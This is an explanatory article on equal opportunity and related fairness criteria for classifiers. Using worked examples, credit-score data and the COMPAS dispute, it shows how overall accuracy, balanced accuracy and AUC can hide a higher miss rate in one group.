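# Equality of Opportunity as a Test for Deployed AI Models: Can Overall Accuracy Hide Missed Cases in One Group?

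## How an accurate model can miss one group more often

In machine learning, equality of opportunity is a fairness criterion that requires a model sorting cases into two classes, such as sick and healthy, to catch the same share of the true cases in every group of people. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* with loans, college places and promotions in mind, where a "yes" from the model benefits the person. The requirement also applies to models that look for danger, where a "yes" brings help from a doctor or a moderator and people the model misses don't get that help.

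Developers usually judge a model by how often it is right overall. A model can score very well on this measure and still miss a large share of the true cases in a small group, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

"Safety evaluation" here means testing two kinds of model. The first kind detects danger to people, such as disease on a scan, abuse in a message, or a risk of self-harm in a health record. The Hospitalist reported that in a 2021 study led by Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente, one suicide-risk model caught 41% of cases among White patients and 3% among Black patients. The second kind, called guard models, judges whether the text that people send to another AI model, or that the other model writes, is harmful. Tests of what a chatbot itself will do under pressure are also called safety evaluation, but they are a separate subject.

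### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers give each case (an X-ray, a patient's record, a message) a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for cases that look more like the condition being detected. Somebody chooses a threshold to turn these scores into decisions, and the system flags every case that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more of the true cases but also raises more false alarms.

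The choice of cut-off often has little to do with the model. UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, uses a model to identify patients who may soon need emergency care, so that staff can phone them first. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* that the health system set its cut-off by how much outreach its staff could manage.

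With a threshold, every case has one of four possible outcomes. A positive case is one that truly has the condition, even if the condition is unwelcome.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Negative case | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

These four counts give several rates, which differ in their denominators. The true-positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medicine and recall in computer science, is the share of positive cases that the model flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate (FNR), is the share of positive cases that the model fails to flag, which equals one minus the TPR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of *negative* cases that the model wrongly flags, and one minus the FPR is the true-negative rate, or specificity. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share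 of flagged cases that are truly positive. The base rate is the share of a group's cases that are positive, regardless of what the model flags.

Accuracy is the number of correct decisions, positive or negative, divided by the total number of cases. The miss rate is the share of positive cases that the model misses. When positive cases are rare, a highly accurate model can have either a low or a high miss rate.

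### What an average leaves out

Overall accuracy can hide missed cases even within a single group. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, write accuracy as sensitivity times the base rate, plus specificity times one minus the base rate. They apply this to the exercise electrocardiogram, a test for coronary disease that catches about 60% of people who have it (its sensitivity) and clears about 91% of those who do not (its specificity). The test is 89.4% accurate when 5% of patients have the disease, but 63.1% accurate when 90% do. In the low-risk population, clearing every patient without testing them would be more accurate, at 95%, but would miss everyone with the disease.

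With several groups, the same bookkeeping gives the overall error, which is one minus accuracy:

overall error = sum over groups of (group share) × [base rate × FNR + (1 − base rate) × FPR]

The expression in brackets is one group's error rate. It adds the group's miss rate, weighted by its base rate (the share of its cases that are positive), to its false alarm rate, weighted by the share that are negative. This sum is then multiplied by the group's share of the population, so the weight of the group's miss rate in the total is its population share times its base rate. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population and has a base rate of 5%, that weight is 0.5%.

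Overall accuracy can hide a model's errors on a group simply because the group is small, even when the cases the model must detect are not rare. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, imagine a test set of 100 cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B is 90% accurate overall. Their remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group. In this example, it shows 100% accuracy for A and 0% for B.

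Comparing accuracy by group works less well as a check for missed cases when positive cases are rare. Suppose a model screens 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. Both groups have a base rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 2%, but the miss rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. Accuracy is then 97.6% in A and 96.1% in B, a gap of 1.5 percentage points, while the gap in miss rates is 30 points.

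| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive cases | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Misses | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| False alarms | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| All errors | 216 | 39 | 255 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 96.1% | 97.45% |
| Positive predictive value | 70.3% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% | 13% |

By the identity, the overall error is 0.9 × 0.024 + 0.1 × 0.039, or 2.55%. The resulting accuracy of 97.45% does not show that the model misses two in five of the people in group B who have the condition. People in B with the condition are four times as likely to be missed as those in A, but a reader who saw accuracies of 97.6% for A and 96.1% for B would probably conclude that the model is only slightly worse for B. The accuracies are close because 950 of the 1,000 people in B are negative cases, which the model handles exactly as well as those in A, and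 the extra misses come to only 15 people in 1,000.

Overall accuracy would barely change even if the model missed all 50 positive cases in group B. Errors would rise from 255 to 285, and accuracy would fall from 97.45% to 97.15%. That 0.30-point drop is about the same as the 95% margin of error for an accuracy measured on 10,000 people, and both figures round to 97%.

A group can have higher accuracy even when the model misses a larger share of its cases. If the model raised no false alarms in group B and everything else stayed the same, B would have 20 errors in 1,000 and an accuracy of 98.0%, better than A's, but its miss rate would still be 40%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in chest X-rays analysed for enlarged hearts. Overall accuracy was 87% and sensitivity was 47%, while one cluster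 of images, found by an algorithm rather than drawn along demographic lines, had an accuracy of 91% and a sensitivity of 15%.

Choosing a model by overall accuracy can mean choosing the one that misses more cases in one group. Suppose a second model has the same false-positive rate as the model in the table but misses 14% of cases in both groups. It makes 260 errors, for an accuracy of 97.40%, so a developer who picks the more accurate model picks the one in the table, which misses 40% of the cases in B. There is an argument for that choice, because the model in the table misses 65 people in all and the second misses 70. Whether finding five more people justifies such an unequal distribution of misses is a question about values, and a developer who compares only accuracy would not see it.

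Averages can similarly mislead a buyer about how a model will perform at a new site. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes work at MIT in which the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting.

### Balanced accuracy and F1

Evaluators have long known that accuracy makes a model look better than it is when positives are rare, and they have alternatives such as balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, so positive cases count for half of the score however few there are. For the model in the table, the pooled true-positive rate is 87% and the true-negative rate is 98%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 92.5%. It would be 94% if the model missed 10% of positive cases in both groups, and 89.5% if it missed every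 positive case in B.

Balanced accuracy changes more than accuracy does, but 89.5% still looks respectable. It corrects for positive cases being rare, but not for group B contributing only 50 of the 500. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of language models that label hate speech, reports a similar problem. All four models agreed strongly with the reference labels on balanced accuracy, yet one missed hateful statements about women up to 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements.

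In the worked example, calculating balanced accuracy separately for each group makes the disparity much easier to see (94% for A, 79% for B). But this doesn't reveal a difference in miss rates when false negatives and false positives offset each other. If one group has a true-positive rate of 90% and a true-negative rate of 70%, and another has the reverse, both have a balanced accuracy of 80%, even though the model misses 10% of positive cases in the first group and 30% in the second.

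Tests of guard models often report F1, which combines positive predictive value with recall (the true-positive rate). *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of eleven guard models, reports F1 alongside recall and the false-positive rate, so readers can see which kind of error a model makes. But pooled recall is still an average over groups. In the worked example, F1 is 0.77, and it would be 0.79 if the miss rate were 10% in both groups.

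### AUC, which involves no threshold

The other common substitute is AUC (area under the curve), also written AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 means the scores are no better than chance, and 1 means every positive case outscores every negative case. Researchers like AUC because it does not depend on the base rate and they can compute it before anyone chooses a threshold.

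The second advantage is also a problem, because the model's effect on people depends on the particular threshold used, and AUC contains no information about where that threshold is. Suppose the threshold is 0.50. In group A, every positive case scores 0.80 and every negative case scores 0.40. Scores are lower in group B, where every positive case scores 0.45 and every negative case scores 0.10.

AUC is a perfect 1 within A, since 0.80 beats 0.40, and a perfect 1 within B, since 0.45 beats 0.10. It is also 1 for the two groups pooled, because even the lowest positive score, 0.45, lies above the highest negative score, 0.40. Yet at a threshold of 0.50 the model flags every positive case in A and not a single one in B. The miss rates are zero and 100%. (With the population of the earlier example, accuracy would be 99.5%.)

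An AUC of 1 guarantees that a perfect threshold exists, but not that the people running the system chose one. In this case, any value above 0.40 and up to 0.45 would work.

To detect differences between groups that ordinary AUC can miss, Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, use versions of AUC that compare positive cases from one group with negative cases from the other. For a heart-risk score built on data from the Framingham study, AUC was 0.768 among both men and women. But a male positive case outscored a female negative case 79.5% of the time, while a female positive case outscored a male negative case only 73.7% of the time.

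So the cross-group comparison reveals differences that AUC within each group does not, but it would reveal none in the example with the 0.50 threshold. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) expresses overall AUC as a weighted sum of the within-group and cross-group versions, so when overall AUC is 1, all the others must be 1 as well. No statistic that only compares positive cases with negative ones can reveal the problem in that example, because every positive case already ranks above every negative one.

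Comparing positive cases with other positive cases does reveal it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) studies models that score online comments for toxicity. In one of its simulated cases, which is close to the example above, a group's scores shift by a small, constant amount and a perfect threshold still exists. The paper's AUC-based measures did not detect the shift, but its "average equality gap" did. This gap is one half minus the probability that a positive case from the rest of the population outscores a positive case from the group. It is zero when the two sets of positive cases have the same distribution of scores. In the example above, positive cases in A always outscore those in B, so the gap for B is −0.5, the largest shortfall possible.

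Even the average equality gap can hide a difference at the threshold a model uses, because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose every positive case in group A scores 0.70, half of those in group B score 0.50 and the other half 0.90, and the threshold is 0.60. A positive case from A outscores one from B half the time, so the average equality gap is zero. Yet the model misses half of the positive cases in B and none in A. Borkan and colleagues include a simulated group with unusually spread-out scores and report that none of their five measures detected it.

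Such shifts are common in practice. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 133 disease classifiers. Within one hospital, the chest X-ray models' AUC did not differ significantly between race groups, but their false-positive rates at the shared threshold differed, and the group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues report that at UC Davis Health, the AUC for predicting unplanned hospital stays was 0.781 for both White patients and Asian American and Pacific Islander patients, but sensitivity was 39% for the first group and 30% for the second. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a study of automated moderation, one classifier's typical score for harmless text ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold could not work the same way in both languages.

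### Three views of what an audit should demand

The straightforward way to find a gap in miss rates is to compute each group's miss rate at the threshold in use. People in this debate mostly accept this method but disagree about what should follow when the rates differ. A difference is not necessarily a fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even models that perform as well as possible for every group will not generally perform equally well across groups, because the groups' data differ.

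One view, using a criterion from Hardt and colleagues, is that an audit should require equal miss rates because people with the condition have the same claim to be found, whatever their group. Another is that people at equal risk should get equal treatment, which means using one threshold for everyone on a score that correctly reflects risk, even if miss rates then differ. The case for this rule on a University of Toronto course page is that it has the lowest expected loss. A third view is that an audit should weigh misses and false alarms by the harm each does and hold the model to a minimum standard in every group, without requiring equal results across groups.

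## The case for requiring equal miss rates

An older test of equal treatment, *demographic parity*, requires a model to flag the same share of every group, regardless of who has the condition. Hardt and colleagues wanted to replace it for two reasons.

One problem with requiring equal selection rates is that a model can pass while working well for one group and badly for another. A bank could lend to the 30% of applicants in one group who are most likely to repay, and to a random 30% in the other. This can happen unintentionally, because a model with very little training data about a group may be unable to tell which of the group's applicants are likely to repay. Likewise, a screening model that flagged 6% of men and 6% of women would pass even if most of the men it flagged were ill and most of the women it flagged were healthy.

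Demographic parity also rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. If 10% of one group and 5% of another have a disease, a perfect model flags exactly those people and fails because the two rates differ. To pass, it would have to flag healthy people in the second group or miss sick people in the first.

Leaving group membership out of the data doesn't solve the problem, since other features often reveal a person's group. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of a model that can predict a person's gender from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy.

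### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues' alternative is to compare people whose true condition is the same. Write Y for the truth (1 for a positive case, 0 for a negative one), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for a flag) and A for the person's group. *Equalized odds* requires that, for any two groups a and b,

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0

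*Equalized odds* requires the true-positive rate (for y = 1) and the false-positive rate (for y = 0) to be the same in both groups. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true-positive rates. This is the same as requiring equal miss rates, because the miss rate is one minus the true-positive rate. A model can satisfy equal opportunity while raising far more false alarms in one group than in the other.

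A perfect model satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates are, because its miss rate and false-positive rate are zero in every group. A model that flags nobody also satisfies both, since its miss rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in every group, but it is useless. Hardt and colleagues therefore assign a loss to each kind of error and look for the model with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the criterion.

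An auditor can check either criterion using only each person's group, their true condition and the model's decision about them, so outsiders can audit a proprietary model. These facts don't explain why a gap exists, however, because two very different causes can produce identical statistics.

Equalized odds also limits how far apart the groups' flag rates can be. If a group has base rate p, the model flags p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR of its members. When TPR and FPR are the same in two groups, the difference between their flag rates works out as

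(TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates)

If a model satisfies equalized odds, meaning that its miss rates and false-positive rates are both equal across groups, the gap between the groups' rates of positive decisions can never exceed the gap between their base rates. The model's decisions therefore cannot exaggerate a real difference between the groups. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses this kind of reasoning to argue for equalized odds over two rival criteria, equal predictive values and calibration. Equal predictive values don't limit how much a model can amplify a disparity, and neither does calibration when decisions are made by applying a threshold to the score. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy equalized odds and these rivals together. Equal opportunity, which requires only equal miss rates, gives no such guarantee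 because it doesn't constrain false-positive rates.

### Giving each group its own threshold

A developer can meet either criterion without retraining the model by changing how scores turn into decisions. The developer can do this using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the model up and to the right along the curve. A more predictive score has a higher curve.

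The developer first draws a separate curve for each group. For equal opportunity, the developer then picks a true-positive rate and finds the threshold on each curve that achieves it. These thresholds will usually differ. The developer repeats this for other true-positive rates and compares the total loss from errors to find the best shared rate.

In the previous section's example, group A has 9,000 people and group B has 1,000. Suppose that with one threshold for everyone, the model misses 10% of positive cases in A and 40% in B. Suppose also that lowering B's threshold until the model catches 90% of B's positive cases raises B's false-positive rate from 2% to 14%. Misses in B fall from 20 to 5, and false alarms in B rise from 19 to 133. Equal opportunity now holds, and the model finds 15 more people who have the condition but also produces 114 more false alarms.

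Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both groups must have the same false-positive rate as well as the same true-positive rate, which puts them at the same point on the graph. Two ROC curves may meet only at the ends, where the model is useless because it flags everyone or no one. In the example, A's curve lies above B's, and no threshold for B gives a true-positive rate of 90% with a false-positive rate of only 2%, so matching the groups requires making the model worse for A.

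Randomizing some decisions can give groups A and B the same miss rate and the same false-positive rate. Suppose a strict threshold in A catches 80% of positive cases with a 1% false-positive rate, and a loose one catches all of them with a 27% false-positive rate. The system flags everyone above the strict threshold, nobody below the loose one, and each person in between with 50% probability. On average, it catches 90% of A's positive cases with a 14% false-positive rate, the same as in B.

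| | One threshold | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, A and B | 10% and 40% | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
| False-positive rate, A and B | 2% and 2% | 2% and 14% | 14% and 14% |
| People missed | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 190 | 304 | 1,330 |

Moving from equal opportunity to equalized odds adds 1,026 false alarms in group A without finding any more cases. A different shared point would distribute the extra errors differently, but it can never lie above the lower of the two curves. Equal opportunity lets each group stay on its own curve, so it avoids this constraint and needs no randomization as long as the curves have no jumps.

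If the original score is as predictive as possible given the data, the adjusted model is the best of all models that satisfy the criterion. Hardt and colleagues still treat adjustment as a last resort, for developers who can no longer improve their data or features.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested what the criteria would cost in practice, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 from the US credit agency TransUnion. The data covered four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic. Anyone who failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter. A positive case is a person who does *not* default, so a miss is a reliable borrower whom the lender turns away.

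The study's example is a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a loan to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good borrower. Without any constraint, the lender earns the most by setting each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group do not default. The table shows the share of this maximum profit that the lender keeps under four rules.

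| Rule | What must be the same for every group | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants who qualify | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity closed that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best for white applicants, and equalized odds required the lender to give up that advantage.

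These percentages are best read as a comparison between the rules. To make the differences between the criteria easier to see, the study counted default on *any* account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan (about 18% against 2% at a typical cut-off). It also changed only the thresholds on an existing score. *Classification*, which uses the same data, notes that this may overstate the loss, since a lender who could retrain the score for each criterion might do better.

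### Who pays for a poor model

The profit figures also show who is harmed by poor prediction, which matters for Hardt and colleagues' main practical argument. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to learn how to judge a small group, so it turns away many of the group's good borrowers, who can't do anything about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group. If it can't tell them apart from the bad ones, it has to lend to more people who default. This shifts the burden of poor prediction from the borrowers to the lender, which loses money until it improves the model.

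The worked example shows how large this incentive is under each rule. Suppose the developer could collect enough data to make the model as good for group B as it is for group A. With one threshold for everyone, that would remove 15 of the model's 255 errors, which a developer might reasonably decide isn't worth the expense. Under equal opportunity, it would remove 114 of 354 errors, all of them false alarms. Under equalized odds, it would remove 1,140 of 1,380, because under that rule the model's weaker performance on B also worsens its performance on the 9,000 people in A.

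This applies only partly to detection. A lender bears most of the loss on a bad loan, but the extra false alarms in the example affect 114 healthy people in group B. If a flag leads to a phone call from a nurse, the hospital bears nearly all of the cost. If it leads to a biopsy, much of the burden of the correction falls on group B, the group the model serves badly. The developer may then feel little pressure to improve the model.

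Publishing error rates by group may help even where nobody requires them to be equal. *Classification* argues that measuring and reporting these rates can itself push developers towards better data and better models. It adds that if nobody can find a way to bring one group's error rate into line with the others, this raises the question of whether machine learning is a legitimate tool for the task.

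Hardt and colleagues treat a violation of their criteria as a reason to investigate a model further. They say that neither violating nor satisfying a criterion proves whether a model is fair. That judgment takes close knowledge of the particular field. They also warn that the recorded outcome may itself be unreliable or biased. An auditor who failed every model with unequal miss rates would therefore be going further than they did.

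### Equal error rates without group thresholds

At about the same time, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) proposed nearly the same idea in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. They call it "disparate mistreatment" when a model's error rates differ between groups, and they let the user decide which error rate matters. They suggest equal false-negative rates for loans, so that lenders do not refuse deserving applicants in one group more often than in another. For pretrial detention, they suggest equal false-positive rates, because they consider jailing an innocent person worse than releasing a guilty one.

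They recommend this approach where reliable records show whether past decisions were correct. An auditor can then tell whether a difference in flag rates reflects a real difference in the condition or the model's mistakes. Without such records, as in hiring data full of biased past judgments, nobody can compute a meaningful miss rate, and comparing flag rates may be the better option.

Group thresholds work only if the system has each person's group when it makes the decision. Zafar and colleagues point out that this information may be missing for privacy reasons, or that discrimination law may forbid its use. Their own method needs it only during training. The developer minimizes the model's usual loss while keeping the groups' error rates within a small amount, ε, of each other. Because that condition is hard to optimize directly, Zafar and colleagues replace it with a limit on the covariance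 between group membership and how far misclassified people lie from the model's decision boundary. The finished model can then apply the same rule to everyone without using their group.

An invented example in their paper shows that a classifier can ignore gender and still miss armed women more often than armed men. Three classifiers each select which of three men and three women to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. The first classifier uses only two features, a suspicious bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene. It stops both armed men but only one of the armed women, so its miss rate is zero for men and 50% for women.

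Another of the classifiers has equal error rates, so Zafar and colleagues count it as free of disparate mistreatment. It makes the same decisions as the first for five of the six people, but lets one of the armed men go. This makes the miss rate 50% for both sexes without finding anyone the first classifier missed. It also treats a man and a woman with identical features differently. The example is tiny and meant to illustrate definitions, but it shows that making miss rates equal does not ensure that they are low.

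Miss rates can be made equal by raising them for the groups that have fewer misses. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means making things equal by making some people worse off and no one better off. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) describes a common reply, which is to allow an inequality whenever it makes the worst-off group better off. A supporter of equal miss rates who accepts this reply would want an auditor to ask for a lower miss rate in the group where it is highest, and would not be satisfied if the gap closed only because the other groups' rates rose.

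### The moral argument

Heidari and colleagues use a model from economics to justify giving people with the same true condition the same chance of a correct decision. The model divides everything that shapes a person's prospects into circumstances and "effort." Circumstances, such as race or family background, should make no difference. "Effort" is economists' shorthand for everything else, which can justify unequal results. On a view that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, two people with the same effort should have the same prospects whatever their circumstances.

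To apply this to a classifier, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what they get from the model minus what they deserve. Suppose a flag is worth 1 and no flag is worth 0, and positive cases deserve 1 and negative cases deserve 0. A positive case then has an advantage of 0 if the model flags it and −1 if the model misses it. Positive cases therefore have the same prospects in every group when their miss rates are equal, which is equal opportunity. A negative case has an advantage of 0 if the model does not flag it and 1 if it does, so equal prospects for negative cases mean equal false-positive rates. Equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates together are called equalized odds.

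The derivation relies on the moral assumption that everyone with the same true label is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues think this is often doubtful, since labels describe the world as it is and may reflect past injustice. Someone who defaulted on a loan because an employer discriminated against them has the same label as someone who defaulted through carelessness. Heidari and colleagues endorse no single criterion, and they want anyone who uses this one to examine the assumption first.

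The assumption is easier to accept in medicine. One of their examples is an invasive examination, which everyone with the disease deserves to have and everyone without it deserves to avoid. A fair but imperfect model would give black and white patients who have the disease the same chance of being examined, and those who don't have it the same chance of avoiding the examination. Two patients are equally deserving here because they need the same thing, however they came to need it. This seems a firmer basis for equal miss rates than any available in lending.

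Heidari and colleagues also show that a rival criterion, equal predictive values, assumes instead that people are accountable for their predicted risk and not for what actually happens. The law treats drunk drivers this way, punishing them for the risk they took even if they got home safely. It's harder to see a patient with unusual symptoms as accountable for a low score. The opposing view starts from the fact that a doctor has to act before knowing who is ill.

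*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) collects objections from the social sciences to the Rawlsian idea of equality of opportunity. One is that it does nothing for people whose surroundings have already stunted their ambitions. Similarly, someone who never sees a doctor never gets a score from a detection model, so an audit of the model's miss rate leaves that person out.

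*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives another argument for comparing error rates. Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that predictive values bear on what we should *believe* about a person with a given result, whereas fairness mostly concerns how we *treat* people. One of her examples is an exam taken by 100 women and 100 men. Among students who get an A, 75% of the women and 76% of the men are well prepared. Among those who get a C, 70% of the women and 72% of the men are unprepared. A teacher can therefore trust the grades about equally for both sexes. But 6 of the 66 well-prepared women get a C (9%), compared with 22 of the 38 well-prepared men (58%).

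Hellman compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives, rather than miss rates. That ratio is 20 to 6 for the women and 5 to 22 for the men. She uses it because it reflects how a decision-maker weighs the two errors. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. Convicting black defendants on weaker evidence than white defendants would clearly be unequal treatment, and a difference in the error ratio can be a sign of the same thing. The measure would not catch every gap in miss rates, though, because a model that makes four times as many errors of both kinds in one group has the same ratio in both groups.

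Like Hardt and colleagues, Hellman holds that a gap suggests unfairness but is not itself unfair. Groups with different base rates can have different error ratios even when the decision-maker applies the same standard of evidence to everyone. In her view, a gap creates a duty to investigate. The data may be wrong, as when arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Or the data may be right and the model may be "compounding injustice", Hellman's term for using the effects of past mistreatment as grounds for more of it. If black students left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving early predicts reoffending, then a risk model that uses this predictor penalizes them a second time. By the same logic, an auditor should worry more about a higher miss rate when doctors have long neglected the group.

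### When a miss is the harm that matters

In lending, a positive case is a person who deserves a benefit. In detection, it is a person who needs help, or a message from which someone needs protection. The formula for equal opportunity is the same in both, but the meaning of a miss depends on which outcome the developer chose to call positive. *Classification* describes this as a frequent source of confusion. Many credit models predict default, so they treat default as the positive outcome. Equalizing the miss rate of such a model would equalize how often it fails to flag borrowers who default in each group. It would not help the borrowers who repay, whom Hardt and colleagues wanted to protect.

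A safer approach is to work out who loses from each error before choosing a rate to equalize.

| Use | Positive case | Who a miss harms | Who a false alarm harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan approval | A person who would repay | That person | Mainly the lender |
| Disease screening | A person with the disease | That person | A healthy person who has needless tests |
| Hate-speech detection | A hateful message | The people it attacks | The author of a harmless message |
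| Pretrial risk assessment | A defendant who would reoffend | Possible victims | A defendant who would not have reoffended |

Disease screening most closely matches the original argument, because the person with the condition is also the one harmed by a miss. In pretrial risk assessment, a defendant whom the model misses goes free and benefits from the error. The false-positive rate instead reflects the harm to defendants, as Zafar and colleagues say.

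Hate speech is different because the person harmed by a missed message is usually not the person whose writing the model scored. An auditor who wants to know whether missed messages hurt one group more should group messages by the people they attack. Grouping them by author instead shows whose harmless posts the model removes. A classifier can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

This also limits where Hellman's argument applies. She considers fairness only to the people an algorithm scores, and rejects the legal scholar Aziz Huq's proposal to count the effects on everyone in a minority group, including victims of crime. She argues that a benefit to some members of a group can't make up for unfair treatment of others. That seems right for exams and loans. But in content moderation, counting only the people whose messages are scored would leave out the targets of abuse, whom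 the system is meant to protect.

The case for equal miss rates also depends on what happens after a flag. When a flag leads to a burdensome treatment, for example, Zafar and colleagues suggest comparing how often flags are wrong in each group instead. Hellman, following the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, notes that an institution can reduce the harm of false alarms by changing its response, for example by offering services to people at high risk of reoffending instead of detaining them. Equal miss rates are most attractive when a flag brings cheap, harmless help and a miss can be serious, as with a phone call to a patient who may soon need emergency care.

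Even a phone call takes staff time, though, and when the number of calls is fixed, requiring equal miss rates can increase the total number of missed cases. In the worked example, the single threshold flags 625 people, and equal opportunity at a 90% true-positive rate flags 754. If staff can make only 625 calls, the hospital has to raise both groups' thresholds until the total fits. If each group's curve is a straight line between the points given earlier, the hospital then misses about 17% of positive cases in both groups. Compared with the single threshold, misses fall from 20 to about 9 in B but rise from 45 to about 78 in A, and the total rises from 65 to about 87, because finding each additional positive case takes many more calls in B than in A.

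## The case for treating equal risks equally

A hospital that can make only a fixed number of calls finds the most cases by phoning the people at highest risk, whatever their group. If the risk scores are right, the hospital misses one more case, on average, for every five calls it makes to people at 20% risk instead of people at 40% risk. Supporters of this rule think it is fair as well as efficient, because patients who are equally likely to be ill get the same response.

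An audit based on this view checks that the scores are calibrated within groups: of the people to whom the model gives a 30% risk, 30% turn out to be positive cases, in every group. It also checks that one threshold applies to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the threshold from the costs and benefits of each outcome. In a simple version, flagging someone with risk r prevents a miss with probability r and causes a false alarm with probability 1 − r, so it does more good than harm when

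r × (harm of a miss) > (1 − r) × (harm of a false alarm)

The best threshold for flagging someone is a predicted risk of 50% if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, and 25% if a missed case is three times as bad. As long as each error does the same harm in every group, the best threshold is also the same in every group. Setting a higher threshold for women, for example, would amount to treating a missed case in a woman as less serious than one in a man.

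### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these ideas was about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American criminal courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be arrested again, and some judges use the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests, counting a score of 5 or more as "high risk." *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reproduces ProPublica's main figures.

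| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (high risk, but no new arrest) | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Miss rate (low risk, but a new arrest) | 47.7% | 28.0% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a "high risk" label was about equally reliable for both races, a property called *predictive parity*. In the same data, about 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that label were arrested again. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again.

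Both sides had their numbers right, and their disagreement did not depend on ProPublica's cut-off, which some critics thought too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found large gaps in both error rates at a much higher cut-off too.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's explanation is a single equation. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N positive cases and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR × N negative ones. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. So

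(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 50% and a miss rate of 20% in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 10% and 20%. In the first group it finds 80 of the 100 positive cases. Half of its flags are wrong, so it also flags 80 of the 900 negative cases, a false-positive rate of 8.9%. In the second group it finds 160 of the 200 positive cases and wrongly flags 160 of the 800 negative ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Building the model more carefully can't make these two rates equal while the other figures stay the same. When base rates differ, a useful model can have the same PPV, miss rate and false-positive rate in both groups only if it raises no false alarms.

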